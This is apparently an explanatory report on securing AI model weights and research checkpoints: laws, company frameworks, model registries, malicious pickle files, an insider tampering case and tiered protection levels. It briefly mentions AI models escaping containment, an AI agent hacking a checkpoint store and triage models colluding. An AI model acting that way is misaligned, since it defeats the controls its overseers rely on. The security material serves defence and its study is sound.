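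SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A company has to describe its approach and follow it, so a vague description creates a weak duty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that fines for breaking one's own framework can reach $1 million per violation, but that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, though they must keep the full version for five years. Outsiders may therefore be unable to find out whether a framework covers checkpoints.

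The law's reporting duty is narrower than its security duty. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a helpful-only checkpoint were stolen, with no known injury, the lab would not have to report the theft under that part of the definition.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show compliance by signing the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter contains the most detailed official rules on research copies.

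Signatories must protect their models throughout the lifecycle, until they have either made the weights publicly downloadable or securely deleted them. A lab therefore can't stop protecting a checkpoint just because its project has ended. The code's fourth appendix lists measures for unreleased model parameters, including a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where the developer stores them, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and encryption in storage and in transit. A developer may use other measures that achieve the same objectives, and may phase measures in as a model becomes more capable.

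The registry covers devices and locations, so it should include a researcher's laptop as well as the main storage system. The code does not name checkpoints or fine-tunes separately, but the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pretraining run and count the same developer's later work on it as part of the same model. Read together, the two documents cover a mid-training checkpoint, a helpful-only model and a fine-tune if the underlying model is covered.

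The AI Act is less clear about a model that the lab never offers in Europe. It exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, but its preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A company could argue that an internal-only model is exempt, and a regulator could dispute that.

The code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable for most old checkpoints and small distilled models, because a thief could download something better. It works less well for a hazardous fine-tune, which may be weaker than public models at most tasks but better at a dangerous one. A lab that uses the exemption should compare dangerous abilities as well as general ones.

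Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must name the attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders. Anthropic signed the code in 2025, so its commitment on insiders goes beyond its own ASL-3 standard, although each company decides how capable an insider to plan for. The code also has stricter reporting rules than California's law. It treats the theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must normally report within five days of becoming aware of it. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the AI Act's general cybersecurity duty still applies to companies that don't sign.

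### The White House accord and pre-release reviews

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The controls must monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment, so the accord covers models before release. None of the layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires a company to protect weights from theft.

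The closest provision is that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This would cover an AI agent that broke into a checkpoint store, but not an employee who copied a checkpoint from it.

According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies agreed to announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for them in place by 31 January 2027. A company could include weight security in its standards, but the published deadlines don't require it. The pledges are voluntary, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way of enforcing them. The January deadline is a good opportunity for people responsible for research copies to get checkpoints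 and fine-tunes written into their company's standards.

A separate US framework may be more relevant to unreleased models, but the government has not made it public. Fortune (2026) reported in August that companies can submit models for a 30-day review, during which the models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limits on employees' access. If these restrictions cover only the submitted version, the whole research team could still have access to a nearly identical checkpoint from a day earlier.

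### How specific company frameworks are

Most of the uncertainty above comes from loose wording in the companies' own policies, and a December 2025 study measured how common that is. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

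The method sets two thresholds for protection against theft, a measurable sign of danger and a measurable level of protection that the company must reach once that sign appears. The study uses "containment" to mean security controls against theft or a model's own escape. A good pair of thresholds for containment might be a particular score on a weapons test and the ability to withstand a particular class of attacker. The study scores the thresholds under risk analysis and evaluation, and the protective measures under risk treatment.

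| Part of the framework | Median company | Score if one company matched the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis and evaluation, including thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment, including containment measures | 21% | 54% |
| Whole framework | 18% | 54% |

The first two rows mix containment with other subjects, such as safeguards against misuse by customers, so they are only a rough guide to weight protection. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, for a policy it has since rewritten, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and commit to developing protections later without specifying them.

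The scores measure companies' written policies, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ. A lab with a vague policy may still guard its checkpoints well. But SB 53 lets the state judge a company by its published framework, so vague wording now has legal consequences. Some scores may also be low because the companies are being compared with much older industries.

### Coverage of five kinds of copy

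The table applies each document to five kinds of research copy. "Named" means the document mentions that kind of copy. "Implied" means its general wording appears to cover the copy if the model meets the document's conditions. These entries are interpretations, and a court or regulator could disagree. For Anthropic, the table uses Version 2.2, the last version before the rewrite, as a historical comparison.

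Rules and company commitments cover adapters most weakly. An adapter trained on hazardous material can hold the dangerous part of a fine-tune in a file of a few gigabytes. A lab can close this gap in its own policy by protecting every adapter at least as strongly as the fine-tuned model it would produce.

| Document | Mid-training checkpoint | Helpful-only model | Hazardous fine-tune | Small distilled model | Adapter |
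|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Version 2.2 (no longer in force) | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied, if it reaches a threshold itself | Not stated |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Implied at the Critical level | Not stated | Not stated | Named, if unexpectedly capable | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
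| California's SB 53 | Implied once training passes 10²⁶ operations | Implied | Implied | Not stated, and probably outside | Not stated |
| EU code of practice | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied only if it poses systemic risk itself and no downloadable model is stronger | Not stated |
| White House accord, as reported | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

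## Finding and registering every copy

The EU code requires signatories to register the places where they store unreleased weights. A lab needs such a list even where the law doesn't require one, because it can't restrict, monitor or delete a copy it doesn't know about. A model registry records which copies exist, where they are, what they came from and who owns them.

AI labs publish little about how they keep their registries, so the procedure and registry entry below are proposals based on common practice in storage and security.

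### From scan to register

1. List every file in every place that could hold weights.
2. Pick out the weight files by format, size and hash (a fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents).
3. Match each weight file to the training job that wrote it.
4. Assign an owner, who should be a named person.
5. Record the copy in the registry.
6. Repeat the scan on a schedule, for example weekly, and investigate any weight file that is new and unregistered.

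The first step is the easiest to do badly, because each kind of storage can hold files that an ordinary listing leaves out.

| Place | What it is | Copies that a simple scan misses |
|---|---|---|
| Object stores | Cloud storage that keeps files in "buckets" | Old versions that remain after someone deletes or overwrites a file; buckets in forgotten accounts |
| Shared file systems | Folders that many machines can open | Private folders that the scanner has no permission to read |
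| Caches | Local copies that make the next start faster | Files on the disks of individual machines, especially machines that are switched off |
| Backups | Scheduled copies of other storage | Weights inside compressed or encrypted archives |
| Container images | Packaged programs with everything they need to run | Weights that a later build step deleted but an earlier layer of the image still contains |

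In the second step, a file's contents are a more reliable guide than its name, since anyone can rename a file. A file in safetensors, a common format for weights, opens with a header that lists each block of weights and its dimensions. A file in GGUF, a format often used for compressed models, starts with those four letters. A scanner can check for both without loading the model.

RAND argues that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor. That is true of a 2 TB file, but a search for very large files would miss adapters and the pieces of a split training checkpoint. For example, a 14 TB checkpoint split among 2,048 processes consists of pieces of about 7 GB each.

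Hashing is slow because the program has to read every byte. At 10 GB per second, hashing the 690 checkpoints from the earlier illustration, each with a trillion parameters, would take about 11 days. Computing the hash when a job writes the file takes much less work, and later scans then only need to cover files without one.

The cluster's job scheduler usually records who started each job, when it ran and where it wrote its output, and these records are often sufficient for the third and fourth steps. For a file older than those records, the dimensions in its header at least narrow down the model family. If nobody claims a file within, say, two weeks, the security team can move it to restricted storage. Deleting it immediately is riskier, because it could be the only copy of a checkpoint that a safety study needs.

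### A registry entry, field by field

In this invented example, a team fine-tunes Heron, an unreleased 400-billion-parameter model, to write better code. At 16 bits per parameter, the fine-tuned weights take up 800 GB.

| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Identifies the exact contents | One hash for each of the 160 files, and one for the list of all 160 |
| Parent model | Shows which copy this one came from | Heron, checkpoint from step 480,000 |
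| Training job | Links the copy to the code, data and person behind it | Job 88213, started on 3 November 2026, with the hash of its container image |
| Changes made | Explains how the copy differs from its parent | Fine-tuned on 50,000 solved programming problems; still 16-bit; refusal training unchanged |
| Location | Lists every place that holds the copy | Research cluster B, project folder; one backup in the main object store |
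| Owner | Names the person who answers for the copy | The researcher who started the job, with the team lead as deputy |
| Protection level | Determines who may use the copy and how | Same as Heron, unless tests justify a lower level |
| Expiry date | Forces a decision about keeping it | 15 January 2027 |

If the team then makes a 4-bit version of the fine-tune, that version needs its own entry, with a new hash and the fine-tune as its parent. A merged model has more than one parent. An adapter's entry should list the base model it works with, and a distilled model's entry should list the model it learned to imitate.

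The parent field is easy to neglect but useful later. If tests show in December that Heron is more dangerous than the lab expected, the security team can follow the parent links to every fine-tune, merge and compressed version and raise their protection the same day. Without those links, the team would have to ask every researcher who had ever used Heron.

On the expiry date, the owner either renews the entry and gives a reason, or deletes the copy and its backup. If the owner leaves the company, the deputy takes over. The lab should also restrict who can read the registry, because a thief could use it to find the strongest models.

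### Copies that hashes miss

A hash shows whether two files are identical. Changing a single bit produces a completely different hash, so a hash can't show that two files are nearly the same. That makes it good at finding exact duplicates and bad at finding the altered copies that research produces all the time:

- Converting a checkpoint to another format can keep every number but rearrange the file.
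- Quantising changes the numbers themselves.
- Splitting a file produces pieces that each have their own hash.

Hashing each block of weights separately can identify some of these copies, including those made by a simple format conversion or by a split that leaves the blocks whole. It fails if the conversion rearranges the numbers within a block or if the copy is quantised.

Lineage, the record of what each copy came from, can also help identify copies that hash matching misses. When a job writes a model, the job system can automatically record the hashes of the weights the job read and wrote. A quantised copy then enters the registry with its parent already listed, even though the two files share no hashes. This works only for jobs that run through the system, so a researcher who converts a model by hand on a borrowed machine leaves no such record.

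If a file has no recorded lineage, the lab can compare the file's weights with those of known models. A 4-bit copy, expanded back to 16 bits, will be very close to its parent. The lab needs a different test for distilled models, because their weights don't have to resemble the original's.

Researchers have developed tests that compare models' outputs to check whether one model descends from another. The method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends many varied prompts to a suspect model and its possible parent, and checks whether their outputs agree more than those of unrelated control models do. The controls are needed because no fixed level of agreement, such as 10% or 20%, proves descent. *Stemma* (2026) warns that signals based on particular responses can shift when someone changes the prompt or adapts the model. Its method groups outputs into a limited set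 of decisions and compares those decisions. It reports more consistent results than earlier methods.

Both methods are probably more useful for identifying a model found outside the lab than for sorting files within it. Many of a lab's models descend from the same few base models, so a test can confirm that two models are related without showing which checkpoint was the parent. Both methods also require running the model being tested, which takes a lot of compute for thousands of files.

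### Estimating how many copies the scans miss

A lab can estimate how many copies it has missed by scanning twice with different methods. As an illustration, suppose the first scan finds 400 copies and the second finds 300, and 240 copies appear in both. The second scan therefore found 240 of the first scan's 400, or 60%. If it found 60% of all copies, its 300 imply a total of 500:

Estimated total = 400 × 300 ÷ 240 = 500

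Together the scans found 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different copies, which leaves about 40 unseen. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. The estimate of 40 could range from roughly 20 to 60 through chance alone.

The calculation assumes that the scans are independent, meaning that a copy the first scan found is no more or less likely than any other to appear in the second. Real scans often break this assumption:

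- **Shared blind spots make the estimate too low.** Suppose there are really 600 copies, but 100 are on machines that neither scan can reach. The scans could still return 400, 300 and 240, so the estimate would stay at 40 when the true number of unseen copies was 140.
- **Scans that cover different places make it too high.** If one scan concentrates on object stores and the other on shared file systems, they might have only 150 copies in common. The formula would then give a total of 800, even if the true number was only 600.

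Shared blind spots are the more likely problem in a lab, because one team usually runs both scans with the same account and the same list of storage systems. Treating the estimate of 40 as a minimum is safer in that case. A better second scan would start from a different source, such as read logs or the scheduler's list of jobs that wrote large files. The lab should also run both scans at nearly the same time, since files that appear or disappear between them reduce the overlap and inflate the estimate.

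The lab can study the copies that only one scan found to learn where the other scan is weak. In this example, the first scan found 160 copies that the second missed, and the second found 60 that the first missed. If most of the 60 are in container images, the lab knows that the first scan needs to cover those images better. The lab can also plant harmless dummy checkpoints in different places and count how many each scan finds, though this tests the scans only in places that somebody thought of.

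### Checkpoint files that can run code

A registry should also help a lab notice when someone has altered a model. RAND's 2024 report on weights focuses on theft and does not cover integrity, which means protection against such tampering. But tampering can also lead to theft, because an altered file can give an attacker a way into the machines that hold other weights.

Many older checkpoints use pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone loads the file. *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on loading such files safely, explains that a pickle file consists of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the model. Those instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that runs commands on the computer. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives an example in which an attacker adds a command to the front of a model file, so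 that loading it deletes everything on the developer's machine.

Attackers have done this with adapters. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes two adapter files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. When loaded in a controlled test, the files ran commands, searched the machine, opened sensitive files and contacted outside servers. They also collected environment variables, settings that often include passwords and keys. Hugging Face had flagged the files as unsafe, but anyone could still download them when Ali reported them in May. If a researcher loaded such a file on a research cluster, its code would run with the researcher's access to checkpoints.

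A discovery scanner faces the same danger on a larger scale because it can read almost everything, so it should inspect files without loading them. This takes some care because pickle content can be inside ZIP, GZ or TAR archives (*DITTO*, 2026).

Formats such as safetensors and GGUF avoid the problem by storing data in a fixed layout with no executable instructions. Other formats are harder to classify. *DITTO* classes Protocol Buffers as a data-only format, but the safetensors study lists ONNX, which uses Protocol Buffers, among the formats open to code injection.

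Banning pickle may leave a lab unable to open some of its old checkpoints. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, has a restricted loader that blocks dangerous instructions. *PickleBall* found that 15% of the Hugging Face repositories with only pickle models contained at least one model that this loader could not open. The failure rate for a lab's own checkpoints may be higher or lower, so the lab should test its converter on old files before it enforces a ban. It should convert them on an isolated machine with no access to other weights.

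### What a signature proves

A safe format prevents the weights file from running code, but it doesn't show whether someone has changed the weights. Model signing can detect such changes. A program hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes and signs the list with a secret key. Before loading the model, another program recomputes the hashes, compares them with the signed list and checks the signature with the matching public key.

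A valid signature proves that the files haven't changed since someone with the secret key signed them. It doesn't prove that the model is safe or that its training went as planned, and a thief who stole the key could sign anything. Signing also doesn't keep weights secret, because a stolen copy passes the check too. And it protects only people who check the signature, since a loader that skips verification will open an altered model without warning.

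### The ByteDance intern

A case at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, shows why a lab has to check its training software as well as its weights. The company dismissed an intern in August 2024 and later sued the intern. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance alleged that the intern had tampered with a research project's code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the team shared its resources. The company said its official projects were not affected. Fortune (2024) reported social media claims of up to $10 million in damage, but ByteDance called some of the online claims "seriously exaggerated", according to Futurism.

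ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. The court rejected both requests and ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

The intern admits interfering with a colleague's jobs about five times in ten days, but former colleagues allege that the disruption lasted four months and affected two projects. They also say that someone altered a shared copy of a language model's weights, and that training on one project recovered only after a team member downloaded a fresh copy (快科技, *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳*, 2026). They say scripts also replaced parts of PyTorch and restored the files' original modification times. No court is reported to have confirmed these further claims.

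If the colleagues are right about the shared weights, a hash check before each job would have caught the change at once, whatever the modification time showed. Altered training code is harder to deal with because the job would write a damaged checkpoint, which the lab would then register and sign as genuine. The example registry entry therefore includes the hash of the job's container image, so the lab can check that the job started with the approved software. An insider with administrator rights could still change the software during the job or disable the check, so another machine should run the check and repeat it during long jobs.

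The civil award was modest, but tampering can also be a crime in China. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that a court sentenced an engineer at another company to five years and ten months in prison in Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

### Blocking unregistered copies or finding them later

A lab can block unregistered weights from storage, or it can accept them and rely on scans to find them. To block them, the lab can set its storage system to accept weight files only from approved jobs, which register the files as they write them. This prevents many forgotten copies, but wrongly rejecting a checkpoint can lose training progress. At Olmo 3's pace, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps means saving one about every 90 minutes. If the system wrongly rejected one and the run crashed before the next, the lab would lose an extra 90 minutes of work on up to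 1,024 GPUs, or up to about 1,500 GPU-hours.

Blocking also encourages workarounds. A researcher with a deadline might save the model to a local disk or split it into pieces that the filter doesn't recognise. Either copy would be harder for the lab to find than the one it blocked.

Scanning for copies after they're made doesn't interrupt researchers, but it leaves each new copy unregistered for a while. With weekly scans that catch every copy, the average delay is three and a half days. If each scan has an independent 80% chance of finding a given copy, the average rises to about five days. Some copies will stay unregistered much longer, because a scan that can't reach a machine one week probably won't reach it the next. Researchers also lose time later, when the security team asks them to identify files they made months ago.

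Either approach depends on automatic registration. At three minutes per entry, registering 690 checkpoints by hand would take a researcher more than 34 hours. The job system can instead create one entry for the run and add each checkpoint's hash, step number and location as the checkpoint is saved.

A reasonable compromise is to accept every write but restrict access to unregistered files. The storage system saves an unregistered file where only its creator can read it and gives that person about a day to register it. Training runs don't lose checkpoints to blocked writes, and researchers have a reason to register promptly because their colleagues can't open the file until they do. Strict blocking still makes sense in places where weights shouldn't be stored, such as folders open to the whole company. Scans are necessary in both cases because neither rule applies to disks that the storage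 system doesn't control.

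## Giving each copy a protection level

Someone has to choose the protection level recorded in each copy's registry entry. Copies need different levels because a single level for all of them, though simplest, would either slow the lab's research badly or leave its best models exposed.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of the company's safety goals, gives some idea of how the strictest protection would affect productivity. Anthropic is studying how its main workflows would run under extreme security, including on networks with no outside connection. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to test the loss of productivity. The roadmap gives no figure for that loss. A lab might accept it to protect its strongest model, but would have little reason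 to do so for a 275-million-parameter test model.

A protection level that suits the average copy, which is worth little, is too low for the few copies that are worth a great deal. Some of those few may be copies of models that never reach customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an unreleased model, Model 2, that it doesn't plan to release. A lab that raised protection only at launch would never raise it for such a model.

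*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on internal models, proposes "differential" security, with stronger controls for any internal model that poses more risk than the company's best public one. It places leading companies at roughly RAND's SL3 today and argues that these riskier models should withstand at least OC4 attackers. According to the essay, many internal models need nothing extra, and proposals that ignore costs lead to inertia.

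### What the SL5 draft standard specifies

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what a lab would need to reach SL5, the top level on RAND's scale. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart co-leads. The group wants labs to have the option, by 2028 or 2029, of activating SL5 within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo (2025) also argues for building the tools early without necessarily using them all at once, because tight security can slow development.

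The draft is an "overlay" on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. It keeps the catalogue's text, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance. For example, NIST's control on dual authorisation has a blank for the actions that need two people's approval. Thiergart and colleagues let each lab choose the actions, but advise it to focus on those involving protected models and their encryption keys.

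The draft calls a protected model a "covered model", meaning a frontier model that passes capability thresholds the lab has set. Any system that works directly with a covered model's weights has to be inside a weight enclave, an isolated part of a network that itself has no outside connections.

Fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) both need the weights, so researchers would have to do this work inside an enclave. Staff must test and sign all code before it runs there, and the draft bans interactive coding. That would be a big change for interpretability researchers, who often look at one result before deciding what code to write next. The rules are looser in the wider SL5 network, where staff can prototype quickly and AI models can run experiments on confined machines. Lower-risk models also stay outside the enclaves.

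The draft also sets out five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. The lab assigns one to every position according to its access to covered models and critical infrastructure. Each level adds to the obligations of the previous one.

| Level | What the draft adds for people in these positions |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal record checks and account audits |
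| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Notice of travel, and interviews with the person and their references |
| SenL-5 (custodians of weights) | Intensive monitoring and restrictions after leaving the job; may enter secure areas without an escort, but only in pairs |

These levels apply to people, not to files. A model is either covered or not, and the lab decides which. The draft doesn't settle whether a fine-tuned or distilled version of a covered model is also covered, or what would justify moving a copy out of the category. NIST's text for one control mentions ways to reassign security labels, but the SL5 guidance on that control deals with screening data from outside.

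Thiergart and colleagues also list as open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. Some help may be coming, since Just Security (2026) reports that a June presidential memorandum on partnerships with AI companies mentions "assisting with personnel vetting". Other open questions include how low to set the cap on data leaving an enclave, and whether technical checks on what code does with the weights are practical for fine-tuning and interpretability. The draft is therefore a better guide to protecting a lab's most valuable copies than to assigning protection levels to the rest.

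### A default rule for new copies

To sort the rest, a lab needs a scale of protection levels and a rule that automatically assigns a level to each new copy. ANSSI's *Sensitive Data and Processing* (2025), guidance from France's national cybersecurity agency, recommends one scale for the whole organisation, based on the likely impact of a compromise. The table adapts the guidance's three levels to model weights and adds a fourth, "open", for copies that need no secrecy. The examples are suggestions.

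| Level | Likely impact of theft | Typical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Open | None | Public models, checkpoints saved before training began |
| Low | Minor | Small classifiers, old models that are weaker than public ones |
| Sensitive | Significant or serious | Less capable commercial models and their ordinary fine-tunes |
| Highly sensitive | Critical | The strongest model, released or not; any model with hazardous skills |

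A simple default is for a new copy to inherit its parent's level. The level goes up if someone removes safeguards or adds hazardous skills, and goes down only if evidence supports lowering it. The registry already records each copy's parent, so the job system can fill in the level when it saves the file.

Anthropic appears to do something similar. Its February 2026 Risk Report sorts models into two tiers by capability. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 needed the stronger ASL-3 protections, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 did not. The report gives no separate capability results for most fine-tuned models, which it describes as "presumably similar to underlying base models". This was fairly safe to presume at the time, because the most capable base for those fine-tunes was Haiku 4.5. It would be riskier for fine-tunes of a lab's strongest model, where a small gain in a dangerous skill matters more.

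### Four copies that test the rule

Read literally, the rule assigns the wrong level to a half-trained checkpoint with no evaluation. Each checkpoint's parent is the one before it, and the chain leads back to random numbers, which are open. As recommended earlier, every checkpoint should instead get the level the lab expects the finished model to need.

If the forecast turns out too low, the lab has to raise the protection level of every checkpoint and backup from the run at once, which is difficult if it has nowhere secure enough to put them. Nevo suggests that small, highly secure pilot facilities could also serve as emergency storage for models found to be critical only after training. If the forecast turns out too high, testing one checkpoint can justify lowering the protection level of many copies. When a checkpoint is weaker than public models, including at dangerous tasks, that is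 good evidence that earlier checkpoints from the same run are weaker too.

**A helpful-only model.** Under the rule, a helpful-only version of a sensitive model becomes highly sensitive. The risk of theft is a modest reason for this, because a thief could remove the ordinary version's refusals anyway. The risk of misuse inside the lab is a better reason, because anyone who can prompt the helpful-only version gets its full help without altering or stealing anything.

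Safeguards can make a large difference while they are in place. Anthropic judged that, without safeguards, its Mythos 5 model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By contrast, the classifiers (filters that check requests) on its Fable 5 model pass cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on them.

Safeguards of this kind can also disappear without any change to the weights. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and roughly 50,000 people had access. Because the weights file would have had the same hash with or without the classifiers, a registry should also record which safeguards are running wherever people can use a copy. Switching one off should trigger the same review as training a helpful-only version.

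If the parent is already rated highly sensitive, the helpful-only version can't be rated any higher. The lab can still give it an earlier expiry date and a smaller group of users, and should record why it considers the model safe to use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney and Maheshwari, 2026) recommends a risk report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

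**A small distilled model.** The rule should treat the model it was distilled from as its parent. A seven-billion-parameter model distilled from the lab's strongest one therefore starts as highly sensitive, which will often be too strict. Before lowering its protection level, the lab should test it on dangerous tasks, including after some extra fine-tuning to bring out hidden ability, and compare its results with those of the best downloadable models of any size.

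If the small model does deserve the top level, it is harder to protect than a large one. The SL5 draft relies heavily on limiting how fast data can leave an enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the weights are much larger than the enclave's normal output. For example, under a cap of 20 GB a day, stealing a 2 TB model would take 100 days, while stealing a distilled model of 14.2 GiB would take about 18 hours.

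A thief who steals an adapter for a public base model can download the base model and so obtain the whole fine-tuned model. If the adapter inherited the base model's protection level, it would be unprotected. That is fine if the fine-tuned model needs no protection, for example because the adapter only teaches it a house style from published text.

The adapter's level should therefore depend on what the training added. If the lab trained it on hazardous biology data, raising it one step from open to low would be too little, and it should go straight to the level that the new skill requires. If the lab trained it on answers from its strongest model, that model is a second parent. If the training data was confidential, the adapter should be at least as well protected as the data, since a model can memorise parts of it.

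With these corrections, the rule becomes:

1. Set a level for each training run before it starts, and give it to every checkpoint.
2. Give any other copy the highest level among its parents, counting models it learned from and confidential training data.
3. If someone removes safeguards or adds hazardous skills, raise the copy to the level that the result deserves, even if that is several steps up.
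4. Lower a copy only when test results support it, and record those results in the registry.

### The risk of putting almost everything at the top

The main objection to inheritance is that it pushes nearly every copy to the top level. Research concentrates on the newest and strongest model, so most copies descend from it. If a lab has 1,000 registered copies, of which 690 are checkpoints of its strongest model and 110 are fine-tunes and compressed versions of it, the rule labels all 800 highly sensitive. Security staff then can't tell from the label which copies need the most attention. Researchers face the strictest controls even on throwaway experiments, and some will look for ways around those controls.

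Automatic expiry removes many of these copies. If the lab in this example deletes nine out of ten checkpoints after 30 days, 69 remain, and the number of highly sensitive copies falls from 800 to 179. Those 179 are still 47% of the 379 copies left. Expiry also doesn't help a researcher who needs to work on one of those copies today.

A quick downgrade review helps that researcher, but it takes staff time. At four hours each, reviewing the 110 fine-tunes and compressed versions would take 440 hours, or 11 weeks for one person. If they fall into 20 families of near-identical copies, and one decision can cover a family, the work would take two weeks. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends automated triage to identify which models need full testing, partly by how each differs from its base. It also warns that if AI does the triage, the models involved might collude.

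Testing too quickly is also risky, because it can miss an ability that a little more fine-tuning would reveal. The mistake is hard to reverse once people have copied the file to less secure places. A copy should therefore stay at its current level while a request to change it is pending, and the lab should employ enough reviewers to keep the wait to a few days.

Researchers can also do more of their work on smaller or public models. Someone building an interpretability tool, for example, could write and debug it on Olmo 3, whose weights are open, and run only the finished code on the protected model. This would make the SL5 draft's ban on interactive coding easier to work under. Some work still needs the strongest model, since a lab has to test that model's own dangerous abilities and some behaviour may not appear in weaker ones.

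The objection is therefore a good reason to pay for reviews, but a weak reason to start new copies at a lower level. A copy that starts too low may be stolen before anyone tests it, which is worse than the time researchers lose when a copy starts too high. A lab can check whether its reviews are keeping up by tracking the share of copies at the top level and the median wait for a downgrade decision.

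## Keeping weights in central stores and working through interfaces

A protection level has no effect until the storage system enforces it, and a lab can't enforce one on files scattered across clusters, caches and personal folders. RAND's 2024 report therefore recommends keeping all copies of the weights in a limited number of monitored systems, and calls this a prerequisite for many other controls. It also recommends that staff work with weights through interfaces that make copying hard, so that few people need to open the files.

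### A few managed stores

RAND's storage requirements become stricter with each security level. At SL2, weights stay on servers with built-in encryption and access control, and are never saved as ordinary files on an arbitrary file system. At SL3, the lab keeps them in a small number of centrally managed locations, on machines that aren't also used for less secure work, and researchers can't make extra copies. Anyone setting up a new data centre or duplicating a production model needs approval each time, for a fixed number of copies. At SL4, the stores are physically separate from other systems and have only a few defined connections to them.

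A lab can have several weight stores and still manage them centrally. RAND allows separate copies for training, research and production. Training needs storage close to the GPUs, because writing a 14 TB checkpoint in five minutes takes about 47 GB per second. Reading finished weights takes less bandwidth. A 2 TB model loads over a 100-gigabit link in under three minutes, so an evaluation cluster could read it from the research store each time and keep nothing on its own disks.

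Keeping weights in a central store can remove many copies. In the earlier example of 96 stored copies, 48 remain if both clusters read from one store. If the loading software also compresses the weights in memory, the lab doesn't need to store a second format, and 24 remain.

Central storage has drawbacks too. A single store is a more attractive target, and one stolen administrator account could expose every model in it. An outage also stops everyone's work. A lab can limit the damage by giving each protection level its own store, with different administrators and encryption keys. Old checkpoints can go in an offline store that staff connect only while a job needs it.

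### Networks, write policies and keys

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed ten notable controls on model weights in February, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) repeated them in April for the Claude Mythos Preview model. Four of the controls concern storage and networks. One of these limits how fast data can leave and is explained more fully later. The other three work as follows.

**Network segmentation** separates systems by sensitivity, so an intruder in a less sensitive system can't easily move to one that holds weights. For example, the cluster where researchers try out new tools should have no network route to the store that holds the strongest model.

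**Network source policies** reject requests from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials, so a thief can't use a stolen password or token from their own computer. Such a policy would probably have limited the damage from the access token that exposed 38 TB of Microsoft's data.

**Cloud storage restrictions** stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. Research jobs often have to fetch data from a cloud provider's storage service, and a thief can rent space from the same provider. A firewall that allows all traffic to that provider would also allow uploads to the thief's account. A policy that allows writes only to the lab's own accounts blocks those uploads. The safest version blocks every outside write from the environment, whatever the file contains, because a thief can rename or encrypt weights to disguise them.

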